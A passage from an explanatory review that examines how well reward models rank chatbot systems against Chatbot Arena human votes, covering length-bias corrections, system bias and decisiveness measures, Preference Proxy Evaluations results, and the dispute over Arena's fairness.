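| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 31.7% → 10.0% | 0.869 → 0.971 | 0.910 → 0.939 | 0.874 → 0.961 |
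| RM-Mistral-7B | 32.5% → 10.5% | 0.801 → 0.936 | 0.871 → 0.882 | 0.835 → 0.908 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 32.9% → 9.6% | 0.793 → 0.939 | 0.874 → 0.898 | 0.831 → 0.921 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 37.8% → 11.8% | 0.766 → 0.914 | 0.839 → 0.854 | 0.799 → 0.883 |

The correction works very well when measured against the February ranking. All eight reward models improve. Eurus-RM-7b, the most gameable, rises from 0.766 to 0.914, and three others reach 0.97. GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's own length control reaches 0.975, so a free reward model with about 8 billion parameters can rank systems nearly as well as a large commercial judge, at least by this standard.

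The correction improves agreement with the August ranking much less. Six reward models improve, mostly slightly, and two get worse: BTRM-Qwen2-7b falls from 0.868 to 0.822 and internlm2-7b-reward from 0.905 to 0.882. Averaged over the eight, the correction adds 0.10 to agreement with the February ranking and only 0.01 to agreement with the August one. Some differences between individual reward models are too small to interpret. When Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Arena, only 38 systems appeared on both leaderboards, and even a rise from 0.94 to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07.

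August probably went so differently because the votes themselves favoured length. *LMSYS's Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, reported at the end of that month that the ranking changed once the group controlled for length and Markdown. Arena names length as the dominant style factor in its account of the analysis. If voters reward length, a reward model that also favours length will agree with them partly for that reason, and the correction removes that part of the agreement. BTRM-Qwen2-7b fits this explanation. The correction lowers its agreement with the ordinary August ranking but raises its correlation with the length-adjusted one from 0.843 to 0.868.

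Applying AlpacaEval's regression to the same reward models also lowered agreement with the August ranking for BTRM-Qwen2-7b and internlm2-7b-reward, so the losses seem to come from correcting for length at all rather than from Huang and colleagues' particular method. But the August ranking also covered more systems than the February one, and the published correlations are not enough to separate the effect of different systems from the effect of different votes.

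The length-adjusted ranking is not an independent standard of quality either, because Arena removed length from the votes with the same kind of regression that Dubois and colleagues used. Two rankings adjusted for length will tend to agree more than an adjusted ranking and an unadjusted one, even if the adjustment brings neither closer to what people need.

### When longer answers are better

Huang and colleagues' correction depends on the assumption that quality is unrelated to length. Suppose a reward model scores every answer exactly as it deserves. Half the systems are weak and write answers of 1,000 characters that deserve 1.0. The other half are strong and write answers of 2,000 characters that deserve 2.0. The typical score is then 1.0 at the shorter length and 2.0 at the longer one. The correction subtracts these typical scores, so every system ends up with zero and the strong systems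 tie with the weak ones. In less extreme cases, a strong system keeps any advantage it has over others that write at the same length, but loses the part that usually goes with length.

People often prefer fuller answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, concedes that human preference may depend on length, since thorough explanations tend to be longer and users sometimes ask for detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separate the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness and consistency. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times, which added length but no information, GPT-4 as a judge rated them lower than the originals. When they asked for more detail, it rated the answers higher. So at least some of the apparent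 preference for length is a preference for information, which a character count does not distinguish from padding.

Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. With GPT-4 again as the judge, the prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. Length control would probably remove much of such a gain. In Dubois and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail added 14 points to its uncorrected win rate but less than 2 to its length-controlled one. GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, judged those answers, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was useful information and how much was padding.

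Any useful information the correction removes would have helped readers judge which system people will like. Dubois and colleagues could fairly reply that their figure describes a hypothetical comparison between answers of equal length, and they list the equal-length assumption among the method's limitations. But a leaderboard's readers choose between systems based on the answers they actually produce, whatever their length.

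Longer answers sometimes receive lower scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a network that scores a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score falls from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the answers to 0.13 for those that reach the length limit. The accuracy of the answers falls almost as much, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the drop in score reflects wrong answers rather than a bias against long ones. Subtracting the whole length trend from the scores would remove mostly correct information about which answers are right.

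Another problem is that Huang and colleagues fit their curve to answers from all prompts together, while a ranking compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model's scores can differ between prompts by an arbitrary constant. If that constant is higher for prompts that call for long answers, the typical score will rise with length even if length doesn't affect the scores within any prompt. The correction would then penalise long answers for no reason.

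On AlpacaEval, the correction evidently reduced the effect of length within a prompt, because gameability, which compares answers to the same instructions, fell for all eight reward models. An evaluator using other prompts would have to check again, and a lower overall correlation between score and length would not be enough to show that the effect had fallen. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction estimated from a set of answers is bound to look successful on that same set.

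Huang and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail. If every prompt asks for a concise answer, for instance, length and quality are plainly related. They therefore offer a constant γ that sets how much of the typical difference to subtract:

corrected margin = original margin − γ × (difference in typical scores).

With γ = 1 the earlier example gives −0.4, and with γ = 0.5 it gives a tie. They tested different values on RewardBench and in training, but not in the ranking of the 184 systems. On RewardBench the best average result came at γ = 1.4, which favors short answers. This helped because the shorter answer is the better one 60% of the time on that benchmark. On prompts for which people want detail, the best value would be below 1, and finding it requires human judgments of answers to those prompts.

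## System bias: eight reward models tested against the Chatbot Arena ranking

Answer length is only one trait that can lead a reward model to overrate a system. Gera and colleagues at IBM Research measured overrating regardless of its cause. They had 48 automatic judges, eight of them reward models, score the same answers from 63 systems. Then they compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

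### Judges, prompts and votes

The 500 prompts came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions built to resemble the "English Hard Prompts" category on Chatbot Arena. The reward models had 3 to 20 billion parameters. The other 40 judges were ten general language models, each used in four ways. Gera and colleagues asked each model for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". They also asked it whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the fourth method, the model compared the answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

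For the human ranking, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to about 300,000 votes in the English Hard Prompts category, taken from a file that Arena published in August 2024. The votes covered 59 of the 63 systems.

### Agreement with the human ranking

The table shows how well each reward model's ranking agreed with the human ranking, for two ways of combining the scores. The 59 systems form 1,711 pairs, so Kendall's tau also gives the approximate number of pairs each reward model put in the wrong order.

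| Reward model | Tau, ranking by mean score | Tau, ranking by Bradley-Terry fit | Pairs in the wrong order (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.819 | 151 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.763 | 171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.778 | 183 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.757 | 0.765 | 208 |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 0.731 | 0.712 | 230 |
| InternLM2-20b-reward | 0.728 | 0.717 | 233 |
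| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 0.711 | 243 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.641 | 0.628 | 307 |

The best LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B choosing among verbal labels, reached 0.827. It has nine times as many parameters as URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B but got only three or four more of the 1,711 pairs right. But Eurus-RM-7b got about twice as many pairs wrong as URM, so the best reward models' results are little evidence of how well a reward model picked at random would do.

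The top scores also make the LLM judges look somewhat better than they are, because Gera and colleagues tried each language model with four kinds of instruction and several ways of combining the scores, then listed only the most successful combination. The reward models had no instruction to vary. When the Bradley-Terry fit is used for every judge, the eight reward models average 0.74 and the forty LLM set-ups average 0.72.

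The LLM set-ups also varied more than the reward models. Mistral-Large reached 0.81 when it chose a verbal label, but only 0.37 when Gera and colleagues used its probability of answering "yes". An evaluator without human votes to check against could easily have picked the worse set-up. The risk is smaller when choosing a reward model, but RewardBench, the obvious place to look for a good one, isn't a dependable guide. Gera and colleagues suspect that some newer reward models may fit that benchmark a little too closely because their developers aim to do well on it.

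For seven of the eight reward models, ranking by mean score agreed with the votes better than ranking by a Bradley-Terry fit. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Peyrard and colleagues' argument for counting wins, especially since the human ranking also counts wins. Perhaps the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores carries information that counting wins discards. Most of the differences are tiny, though, and the choice of method affects more than about 16 pairs only for ArmoRM.

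A tau of 0.8 is easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. The systems here ranged from small models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct to some of the best commercial chatbots of 2024, and almost any judge can order the extremes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports much less stable results from five LLM judges on 4,000 Arena-style battles among nine systems. Two judges reached a tau of 0.89, two reached 0.67 and one only 0.17. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so misordering four more of them lowers tau from 0.89 to 0.67. The study included no reward models, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

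### Decisiveness

Many judges exaggerate the differences between systems, and Gera and colleagues had to account for this less harmful error before measuring bias. If people prefer system A to system B 70% of the time, a judge may give A 80% or 90% of the wins, which overstates A's lead but still ranks the two systems correctly.

They describe this tendency with a curve that converts human win rates into the judge's win rates:

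judge's win rate ≈ F(human win rate; α).

F is the cumulative distribution function of a symmetric beta distribution, and α is the one number they fit for each judge. They call it the judge's decisiveness. At α = 1 the curve is a straight line, so the judge's win rates match the human ones. Higher values push win rates away from 50%, and lower values pull them towards it. For α = 2 the formula is simple:

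F(w) = 3w² − 2w³.

This is also the chance of winning a best-of-three vote when each voter independently prefers A with probability w. Similarly, α = 5 corresponds to a best-of-nine vote.

| Human win rate | Judge with α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 63% | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

All eight reward models were moderately decisive, with α between 1.39 and 2.49. The LLM judges' α values ranged from 0.60 to 5.49, and the judges were usually most decisive when they chose verbal labels.

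Judges may be more decisive than people because Arena's votes come from many people with different tastes, whose disagreements pull the win rates towards 50%. A judge applies the same standard every time, which fits the comparison with a majority vote. Another possible explanation is that judges rely on superficial signs that an answer comes from a strong system. Gera and colleagues could not determine which explanation is correct, though they think the large differences between judges support the second.

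A more decisive judge needs fewer prompts to rank systems correctly. Suppose an evaluator has only 25 independent prompts and people prefer A to B 60% of the time. A judge with α = 1 then puts A ahead about 85% of the time. A judge with α = 2 gives A about 65% of the wins and puts A ahead about 94% of the time. Decisiveness also explains why a judge with large errors in win rates can still produce a good ranking. Across all the judges, the average squared error in win rates was almost unrelated to tau (a correlation of −0.19 with the Bradley-Terry fit), because the errors mostly favoured the system that people already preferred.

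### Measuring system bias

Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a system as the average difference between the win rates it gives that system and the win rates people give it:

bias towards A = average over opponents B of (judge's win rate of A over B − human win rate of A over B).

A decisive judge will appear biased towards every strong system and against every weak one. To remove this effect, they replace the human win rate with F(human win rate; α), the figure one would expect from an unbiased judge that was equally decisive. Here is an invented example for a judge with α = 2:

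| Opponent of A | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | Raw difference | Expected at α = 2 | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 85% | +15.0 | 78.4% | +6.6 |
| C | 60% | 75% | +15.0 | 64.8% | +10.2 |
| D | 50% | 65% | +15.0 | 50.0% | +15.0 |
| Average | 60% | 75% | +15.0 | 64.4% | +10.6 |

About 4 of the 15 points come from decisiveness and the other 10.6 from the judge's bias towards A. If people found A and D equally good, decisiveness could not explain why the judge gives A 65% of the wins.

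Gera and colleagues summarise a judge's bias as δ, the standard deviation of its corrected biases across all the systems. A δ of 0.10 means the judge typically overrates or underrates a system by about 10 percentage points in win rate.

Some of this apparent bias comes from chance in the human votes. Gera and colleagues excluded ties and pairs of systems with fewer than ten votes, leaving 113,000 votes on 968 pairs, about 117 per pair. The win rate for a single pair can easily be off by several points, but averaging a system's win rates over about 30 opponents removes most of that noise.

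| Reward model | Decisiveness α | Bias δ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1.39 | 0.076 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1.84 | 0.092 |
| InternLM2-20b-reward | 1.90 | 0.098 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 0.100 |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 2.35 | 0.113 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 2.30 | 0.114 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 2.49 | 0.138 |

OffsetBias and Eurus, the reward models at the two ends of this table, were also the extremes among the ten that Huang and colleagues tested for length bias. OffsetBias was the hardest to game by changing the length of the answers, and Eurus was the easiest. Length probably accounts for part of the system bias, but two reward models are too few to tell how much.

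### Bias, decisiveness and good rankings

Across all 48 judges, more biased judges ranked the systems less accurately and more decisive judges ranked them more accurately. But 40 of those judges were LLM judges. The figures that Gera and colleagues published for each judge make it possible to calculate the correlations separately:

| Correlation with tau | All 48 judges | 40 LLM judges | 8 reward models |
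|---|---|---|---|
| Bias δ | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.88 |
| Decisiveness α | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.53 |

Bias is more strongly linked to poor ranking among the reward models than among the LLM judges, though the correlation weakens to −0.71 without Eurus, the most biased and least accurate model. The benefit of decisiveness disappears among the reward models. The more decisive ones tended to rank worse, but with only eight models, the correlation of −0.53 could easily be chance, and it shrinks to −0.34 without Eurus. The pooled result is therefore not a good reason to pick a reward model for its decisiveness.

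The link with bias is partly built into the definitions. If all of a judge's corrected biases were zero, its win rates would be a single increasing function of the human ones, and its ranking would be practically the same as the human ranking. The pooled correlation of only −0.56 is more surprising. One reason is that even a small bias can reverse a pair if the judge leaves only a small gap between the two systems. The judge with the lowest bias, Llama-3.1-8B using the probability of "yes", had a δ of 0.061 but also a very low α of 0.60. Its tau was 0.74, no better than average for a reward model.

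### Athene-70B and GPT-4-0613

Many judges made the same errors. Most judges strongly overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first among all the systems. They underrated GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which people ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38th among the judges. These results pool eight reward models with 40 LLM judges, so they mostly reflect the LLM judges and don't establish how many places the typical reward model would have moved either system.

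Athene-70B's training may partly explain its high scores. According to Nexusflow's model card, *Athene 70B* (2024), the company trained it from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such training usually raises a system's scores from the reward model used in training, and other reward models may have similar preferences. (Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which was trained on a reward model's preferences, is a clearer case.) Nexusflow does not identify the reward model or the preference data on the card. None of the three reward models that Nexusflow has published (Athene-RM-8B, Athene-RM-70B and Starling-RM-34B) was among the eight that Gera and colleagues tested.

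However, LLM judges overrated Athene-70B too, so a quirk that only reward models share cannot be the whole explanation. The prompts may also contribute, because a system that does better on Arena-Hard's prompts than on those written by Arena's visitors would look overrated in this comparison even if every judge scored its answers correctly. On Arena-Hard's usual test, in which an LLM judge compares answers, Athene-70B's training raised the score from the original Llama model's 46.6% to 77.8%, close to GPT-4o's 79.2%. Three of Athene-70B's developers, Evan Frick, Tianle Li and Banghua Zhu, had also helped to create Arena-Hard. They would have known better than most what kind of answer does well on its prompts, though that doesn't mean they trained on them.

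Athene-70B's human rating may also be inaccurate. Nexusflow released the model in July 2024 and the votes run only to August, so there was little time to collect them. For GPT-4-0613, short answers are a plausible cause, since Dubois and colleagues' length control also helped an older version of GPT-4.

Gera and colleagues also checked whether LLM judges overrated themselves. A few did, including Llama-3-70B, which gave itself win rates 9 to 15 points above what the human votes would predict in three of its four set-ups. Most of the other language models tested showed no significant self-preference. A reward model writes no answers, so it cannot favour its own, but it might favour systems related to the language model it was built on. Five of the eight reward models appear from their names to be built on Llama models, and the self-preference check did not cover them.

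### Combining several reward models

Gera and colleagues point out that judges with equal taus can make different mistakes. Combining several reward models might therefore cancel some of their biases. Averaging their raw scores does not work, because one model's scores span about half a point and another's span thousands.

Suppose the narrow-range reward model scores system A's answer at 0.30 and B's at 0.10, while the wide-range one gives A 900 and B 1,000. The raw averages are 450.15 for A and 500.05 for B, so B wins, and the narrow-range model has almost no effect on the result. Now suppose that scores for the same prompt typically vary by 0.1 in the narrow-range model and by 1,000 in the wide-range one. Dividing each model's scores by its typical variation gives A a lead of 2 from the narrow-range model and B a lead of 0.1 from the wide-range one, so A leads by 0.95 on average.

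The evaluator should measure this typical variation within each prompt. Otherwise, arbitrary differences between prompts would inflate a reward model's spread and unduly reduce its influence. Averaging the reward models' win rates avoids the problem of scale but ignores how large the score gaps are.

Gera and colleagues suggest that future work explore combining judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of five LLM judges reached a tau of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the median judge and 0.89 for the best judges. Combining judges thus protected against choosing a very bad one, but it cannot remove a bias that nearly all of them share, such as the one towards Athene-70B.

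### Is the Arena ranking a fair standard?

All these measures depend on the votes being correct and on Arena-Hard's prompts being similar enough to the prompts voters used. Gera and colleagues caution that "human preference" is a collection of many people's differing preferences. Some of those preferences concern length and formatting, which this version of the ranking does not adjust for.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Arena treated developers unequally. They analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They report that some large developers tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the published rating even if all the versions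 are equally good.

They also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others, which gave those companies more data on what users ask and prefer. They counted 205 models that Arena had quietly retired, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. A Bradley-Terry fit assumes that each system's strength stays fixed, so ratings can become unreliable if systems leave while the prompts and opponents change.

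Most of the researchers have a stake in the dispute. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena, and they disclose this. The site's operators also have a stake. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It objected that the claim of gains above 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of noise.

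The size of any rating gain from private testing matters for Gera and colleagues' results. LMArena's estimate of 11 Elo points would turn an even match into a 51.6% win rate, a shift of less than 2 percentage points, compared with the reward models' typical biases of 8 to 14 points. A gain of 100 Elo points would produce a 64% win rate, a shift as large as the worst reward model's typical bias. If LMArena's estimate is roughly right, private testing explains little of the disagreement between reward models and voters. It is even less likely to explain why the judges overrated Athene-70B. Nexusflow thanks Arena's organisers for supporting a private test, but any resulting boost would have raised the human rating and made the overrating look smaller.

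The two sides' figures for open models' share of the data are closer than they sound. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The May 2025 version of Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, which adds up to 38.6%. LMArena defended showing the best models more often, saying this improves users' experience. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores provisional until enough new votes had arrived.

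In one of the disputed experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data with an increasing share of Chatbot Arena material. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this showed nothing about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and has no human votes. That is a reasonable defence of the human ranking, but Gera and colleagues used Arena-Hard's prompts for their reward models. If training on Arena data improves a system's answers to those prompts more than it improves its standing with voters, the reward model will seem to overrate the system when the cause is the choice of prompts. Scoring the same answers that people voted on would avoid this confusion.

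## Systems of similar quality: reward models tested on 16,038 human votes

Gera and colleagues compared reward scores on one set of prompts with human votes on another, so the difference in prompts could have caused some of the disagreement. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ruled this out by having reward models score the same answers that people had voted on. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, is also harder because its 20 systems were closer in quality than Gera and colleagues' 59. All 20 were popular and did well on Chatbot Arena.

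Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 Arena battles in which each system appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then kept a sample of 16,038 votes, or about 84 for each of the 190 pairs of systems. Slightly more than half of the prompts are in English. They ran thirteen reward models and fifteen LLM-judge set-ups on the same battles and compared each one's ranking of the 20 systems with the voters' ranking.

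Four of the benchmark's authors also helped to develop Nexusflow's Athene-70B, and Nexusflow's Athene-RM-70B predicted the votes better than any other reward model.

### Measuring a ranking's confidence

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho compare two orderings but don't account for how sure a judge is of each position. Frick and colleagues add three measures from Arena-Hard that do. All three use resampling, in which the evaluator draws a new set of battles at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates every system's score. Doing this many times gives each system a range of plausible scores.

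*Separability* is the share of pairs of systems whose ranges do not overlap. It involves no human votes, so a judge can have high separability and still be wrong.

*Confidence agreement* compares a judge with the voters on the pairs of systems that the voters separate. A pair counts +1 if the judge puts the two systems in the same order as the voters, −1 if it puts them in the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate them. The score is the average over these pairs. If the voters separate 132 pairs and a judge agrees on 110, contradicts them on 8 and is undecided on 14, its confidence agreement is (110 − 8) / 132 = 77%. The published figures for the full set are all multiples of 1/132, so the voters evidently separated 132 of the 190 pairs and did not separate the other 58.

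The *Brier score* penalises misplaced confidence, so lower scores are better. If system A outranks system B in 90% of the resamples, the judge counts as 90% sure that A is better. The penalty is the squared distance from the truth, which is 0.01 if A is better and 0.81 if B is. A judge that is always 50% sure scores 0.25.

### How 62% accuracy can give the right order

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70% of votes. A reward model picks A on 80% of the prompts but has no idea which voters will prefer B. It agrees with

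0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of the votes, yet it puts A far ahead. Even a judge that knew A was better and always chose it would agree with only 70% of the votes, because voters disagree with one another.

The same accuracy is much less useful when the systems are close in quality. If people prefer A in only 52% of votes, and the reward model correctly predicts 62% of the votes for each system, it gives A 50.5% of the wins. With 500 prompts, it would put A ahead less than 60% of the time.

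Accuracy and ranking are only loosely connected in these results. The table includes the better of two ensembles of LLM judges and a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on votes | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Separability | Confidence agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-judge ensemble (Arena-Hard instructions) | 68.6% | 0.874 | 12 | 84% | 96% | 0.05 |
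| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.821 | 17 | 85% | 94% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.716 | 27 | 79% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 62.0% | 0.516 | 46 | 75% | 64% | 0.22 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.295 | 67 | 76% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.684 | 30 | 79% | 79% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.516 | 46 | 66% | 61% | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.842 | 15 | 69% | 88% | 0.07 |

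Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all the judges but ranked the systems better than any other reward model. The length baseline predicted more votes correctly but got more than four times as many pairs of systems wrong. This is probably because the Skywork model's errors were spread fairly evenly across systems, while the baseline's consistently favoured the wordy ones. Evenly spread errors narrow the gaps between systems, which fits the Skywork model's low separability. On the 5,195 hard prompts alone, it could separate only 38% of the pairs.

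A reward model that ranks AI systems well is not necessarily good for training them. Frick and colleagues used nine of the reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had Arena's visitors vote on the results. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got a rating of 1173, slightly below the original model's 1178. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B got 1216. Across the nine, a reward model's accuracy on votes was the best predictor of the trained copy's rating, while its rank correlations had almost no predictive value. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the benchmark, therefore suggests that accuracy may matter more for ranking responses and Spearman's rho for ranking models.

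Errors in the rankings were concentrated among close pairs. Athene-RM-70B's confidence agreement of 94% means that it misordered at most 8 of the 132 pairs that voters clearly separated. It misordered 17 pairs in total, so at least 9 of its errors were among the other 58 pairs. Some of those may not be errors, since their human order is uncertain.

The narrower range of quality probably also explains why several reward models did worse here than in Gera and colleagues' test. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, for example, had a tau of 0.76 on their 59 systems and 0.52 on these 20.

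### Similar answers and English prompts

Frick and colleagues also calculated the results separately for prompts in English, prompts in other languages, and battles between similar answers. The table gives Spearman's rho for each.

| Judge | All votes | Other languages | English | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
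| LLM-judge ensemble (Arena-Hard instructions) | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.956 |
| LLM-judge ensemble (AlpacaEval instructions) | 0.950 | 0.977 | 0.929 | 0.944 |

Similar answers made ranking harder for all four judges, but the ensembles lost only about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the Skywork model and 0.12 for Nemotron. Part of the loss could come from noise in the human ranking, which was less certain in this subset: voters separated only 107 pairs of systems, compared with 132 in the full set. However, the ensembles were measured against the same ranking, and their scores barely fell.

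The English prompts were harder still. Nemotron put 47 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order on English prompts and 22 on prompts in other languages. A lack of votes cannot explain this, because English prompts had more votes (8,842) than the others (7,196). But the English votes separated only 109 pairs, while the other votes separated 123. The systems seem to differ more in other languages, perhaps because some handle those languages badly, and so are easier to rank there.

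This comparison is arguably more relevant to systems of similar quality than the comparison between similar and dissimilar answers. A strong system and a weak one can give nearly the same answer to an easy question, so similar answers do not always come from systems of similar quality. Frick and colleagues also do not explain how they measured the similarity between answers.

Nemotron's poor results may partly reflect voters' preference for longer answers. When voters chose the shorter answer, Nemotron was the most accurate judge, at 62.7%, compared with 55.3% for the ensemble with Arena-Hard instructions. The rankings in this test were not adjusted for length.

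### Answers that people rate about equally

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in individual answers. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, they collected 15 answers and had 25 people rate each one from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers per prompt. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons, with far more opinions on each answer than preference datasets normally contain.

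They then measured how well the scores of six highly ranked reward models tracked the average human ratings. To isolate answers of similar quality, they progressively removed those with unusually high or low ratings. For pairs of answers, they kept those that the most people had judged about equal. In both cases, the correlation between reward scores and human ratings fell. It also fell on answers the raters disagreed on, and LLM judges showed the same weaknesses.

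Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated on such answers. However, the correlation would fall even if the reward models were no worse at judging them. Suppose a reward score is the human rating plus a random error, and the ratings and errors vary equally. The correlation is then 1/√2 = 0.71. If we keep only answers whose ratings vary half as much, and leave the errors unchanged, it drops to

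0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45.

The average of 25 ratings is also somewhat uncertain, which matters more when the true differences are small. To show that reward models judge similar answers worse, one would need evidence that their errors grow, or that they give widely different scores to answers people find equally good.

But the fall in correlation matters when ranking systems, whatever its cause. An error that is harmless when one answer is much better can decide the comparison when the two are almost equal. Close comparisons may be common. Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of 25 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and found that different models often produced much the same ideas, sometimes in the same words.

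### Systems 40 points apart

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested systems of similar quality more directly, though only with LLM judges. Twelve judges ranked 18 highly ranked Arena systems using the prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The paper compared these rankings with the human-based Arena ratings of July 30, 2024.

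To test how well the judges ranked systems of similar quality, Gao and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs whose ratings differed by no more than a chosen amount. They excluded pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped on Arena, so that judges were not penalized on pairs whose order the votes had not established.

Almost every judge did much worse as the gap in quality between systems narrowed. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval answers, tau fell by 0.25 for systems about 40 Arena points apart. GPT-4o's tau on all pairs was about 0.75 when it compared answers directly. A fall from 0.75 to 0.50 would mean that the share of pairs in the wrong order doubled from one in eight to one in four. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because 18 systems form only 153 pairs, few of them close.

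A 40-point lead means people prefer the better system about 56% of the time. GPT-4o was one of the strongest judges in the study, so there is little reason to expect an ordinary reward model to do better when two systems are this close. But Gao and colleagues did not test any reward models, so the comparison is indirect.

### The gap a reward-model ranking can resolve

None of these studies reports how often reward models misorder systems at a given distance. The table below gives a rough estimate, based on the typical system bias of 8 to 14 percentage points that Gera and colleagues measured. It assumes a reward model with a decisiveness of 2, about average for the ones they tested, and shows the share of wins that the model gives the better system when it has no bias and when bias takes away 10 or 20 points. A 20-point loss could occur if the reward model underrates the better system by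 10 points and overrates its rival by 10.

| Lead on Arena | Human win rate | No bias | 10 points against the better system | 20 points against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 53% | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 points | 56% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| 100 points | 64% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 200 points | 76% | 85% | 75% | 65% |

A typical bias for or against one system is enough to reverse a lead of about 45 points, and biases on both systems can together cancel a lead of nearly 100 if they favour the weaker one. A good reward model's ordering is therefore fairly trustworthy when people would prefer one system at least 64% of the time, and weak evidence when they would prefer it less than about 56% of the time. Between those figures, the result depends on whether the reward model favours one of the two systems. Smaller leads can be trusted between versions of the same system, because their shared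 style should lead to similar biases, but larger leads are needed with a reward model as biased as Eurus-RM-7b.

Human votes also can't reliably separate systems that are very close in quality, though they can detect smaller differences than reward models can. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama, and after about 2,000 battles each, the copies' ratings were still uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

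Newer reward models may be more accurate. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B predicted 79.6% of the preferences in the Chinese part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. No judge in Frick and colleagues' test exceeded 68% on Chinese prompts. But the two papers' figures are not fully comparable, since InternLM2-20b-reward scored 69.4% in the newer paper and 64.6% in the original. Frick and colleagues also warn that developers' training data may come to include the benchmark's public votes, which would inflate later results.

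*DualEval* (2026) compares a public reward model with a proprietary one on Arena votes from only 195 coding battles and 120 mathematics battles. In coding, the public model chose the human winner in 57% of battles and the proprietary model in 74%. In mathematics, the figures were 71% and 88%. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does test rankings, placing 20 Arena systems among others that people have already ranked, but it uses ten LLM judges rather than reward models.

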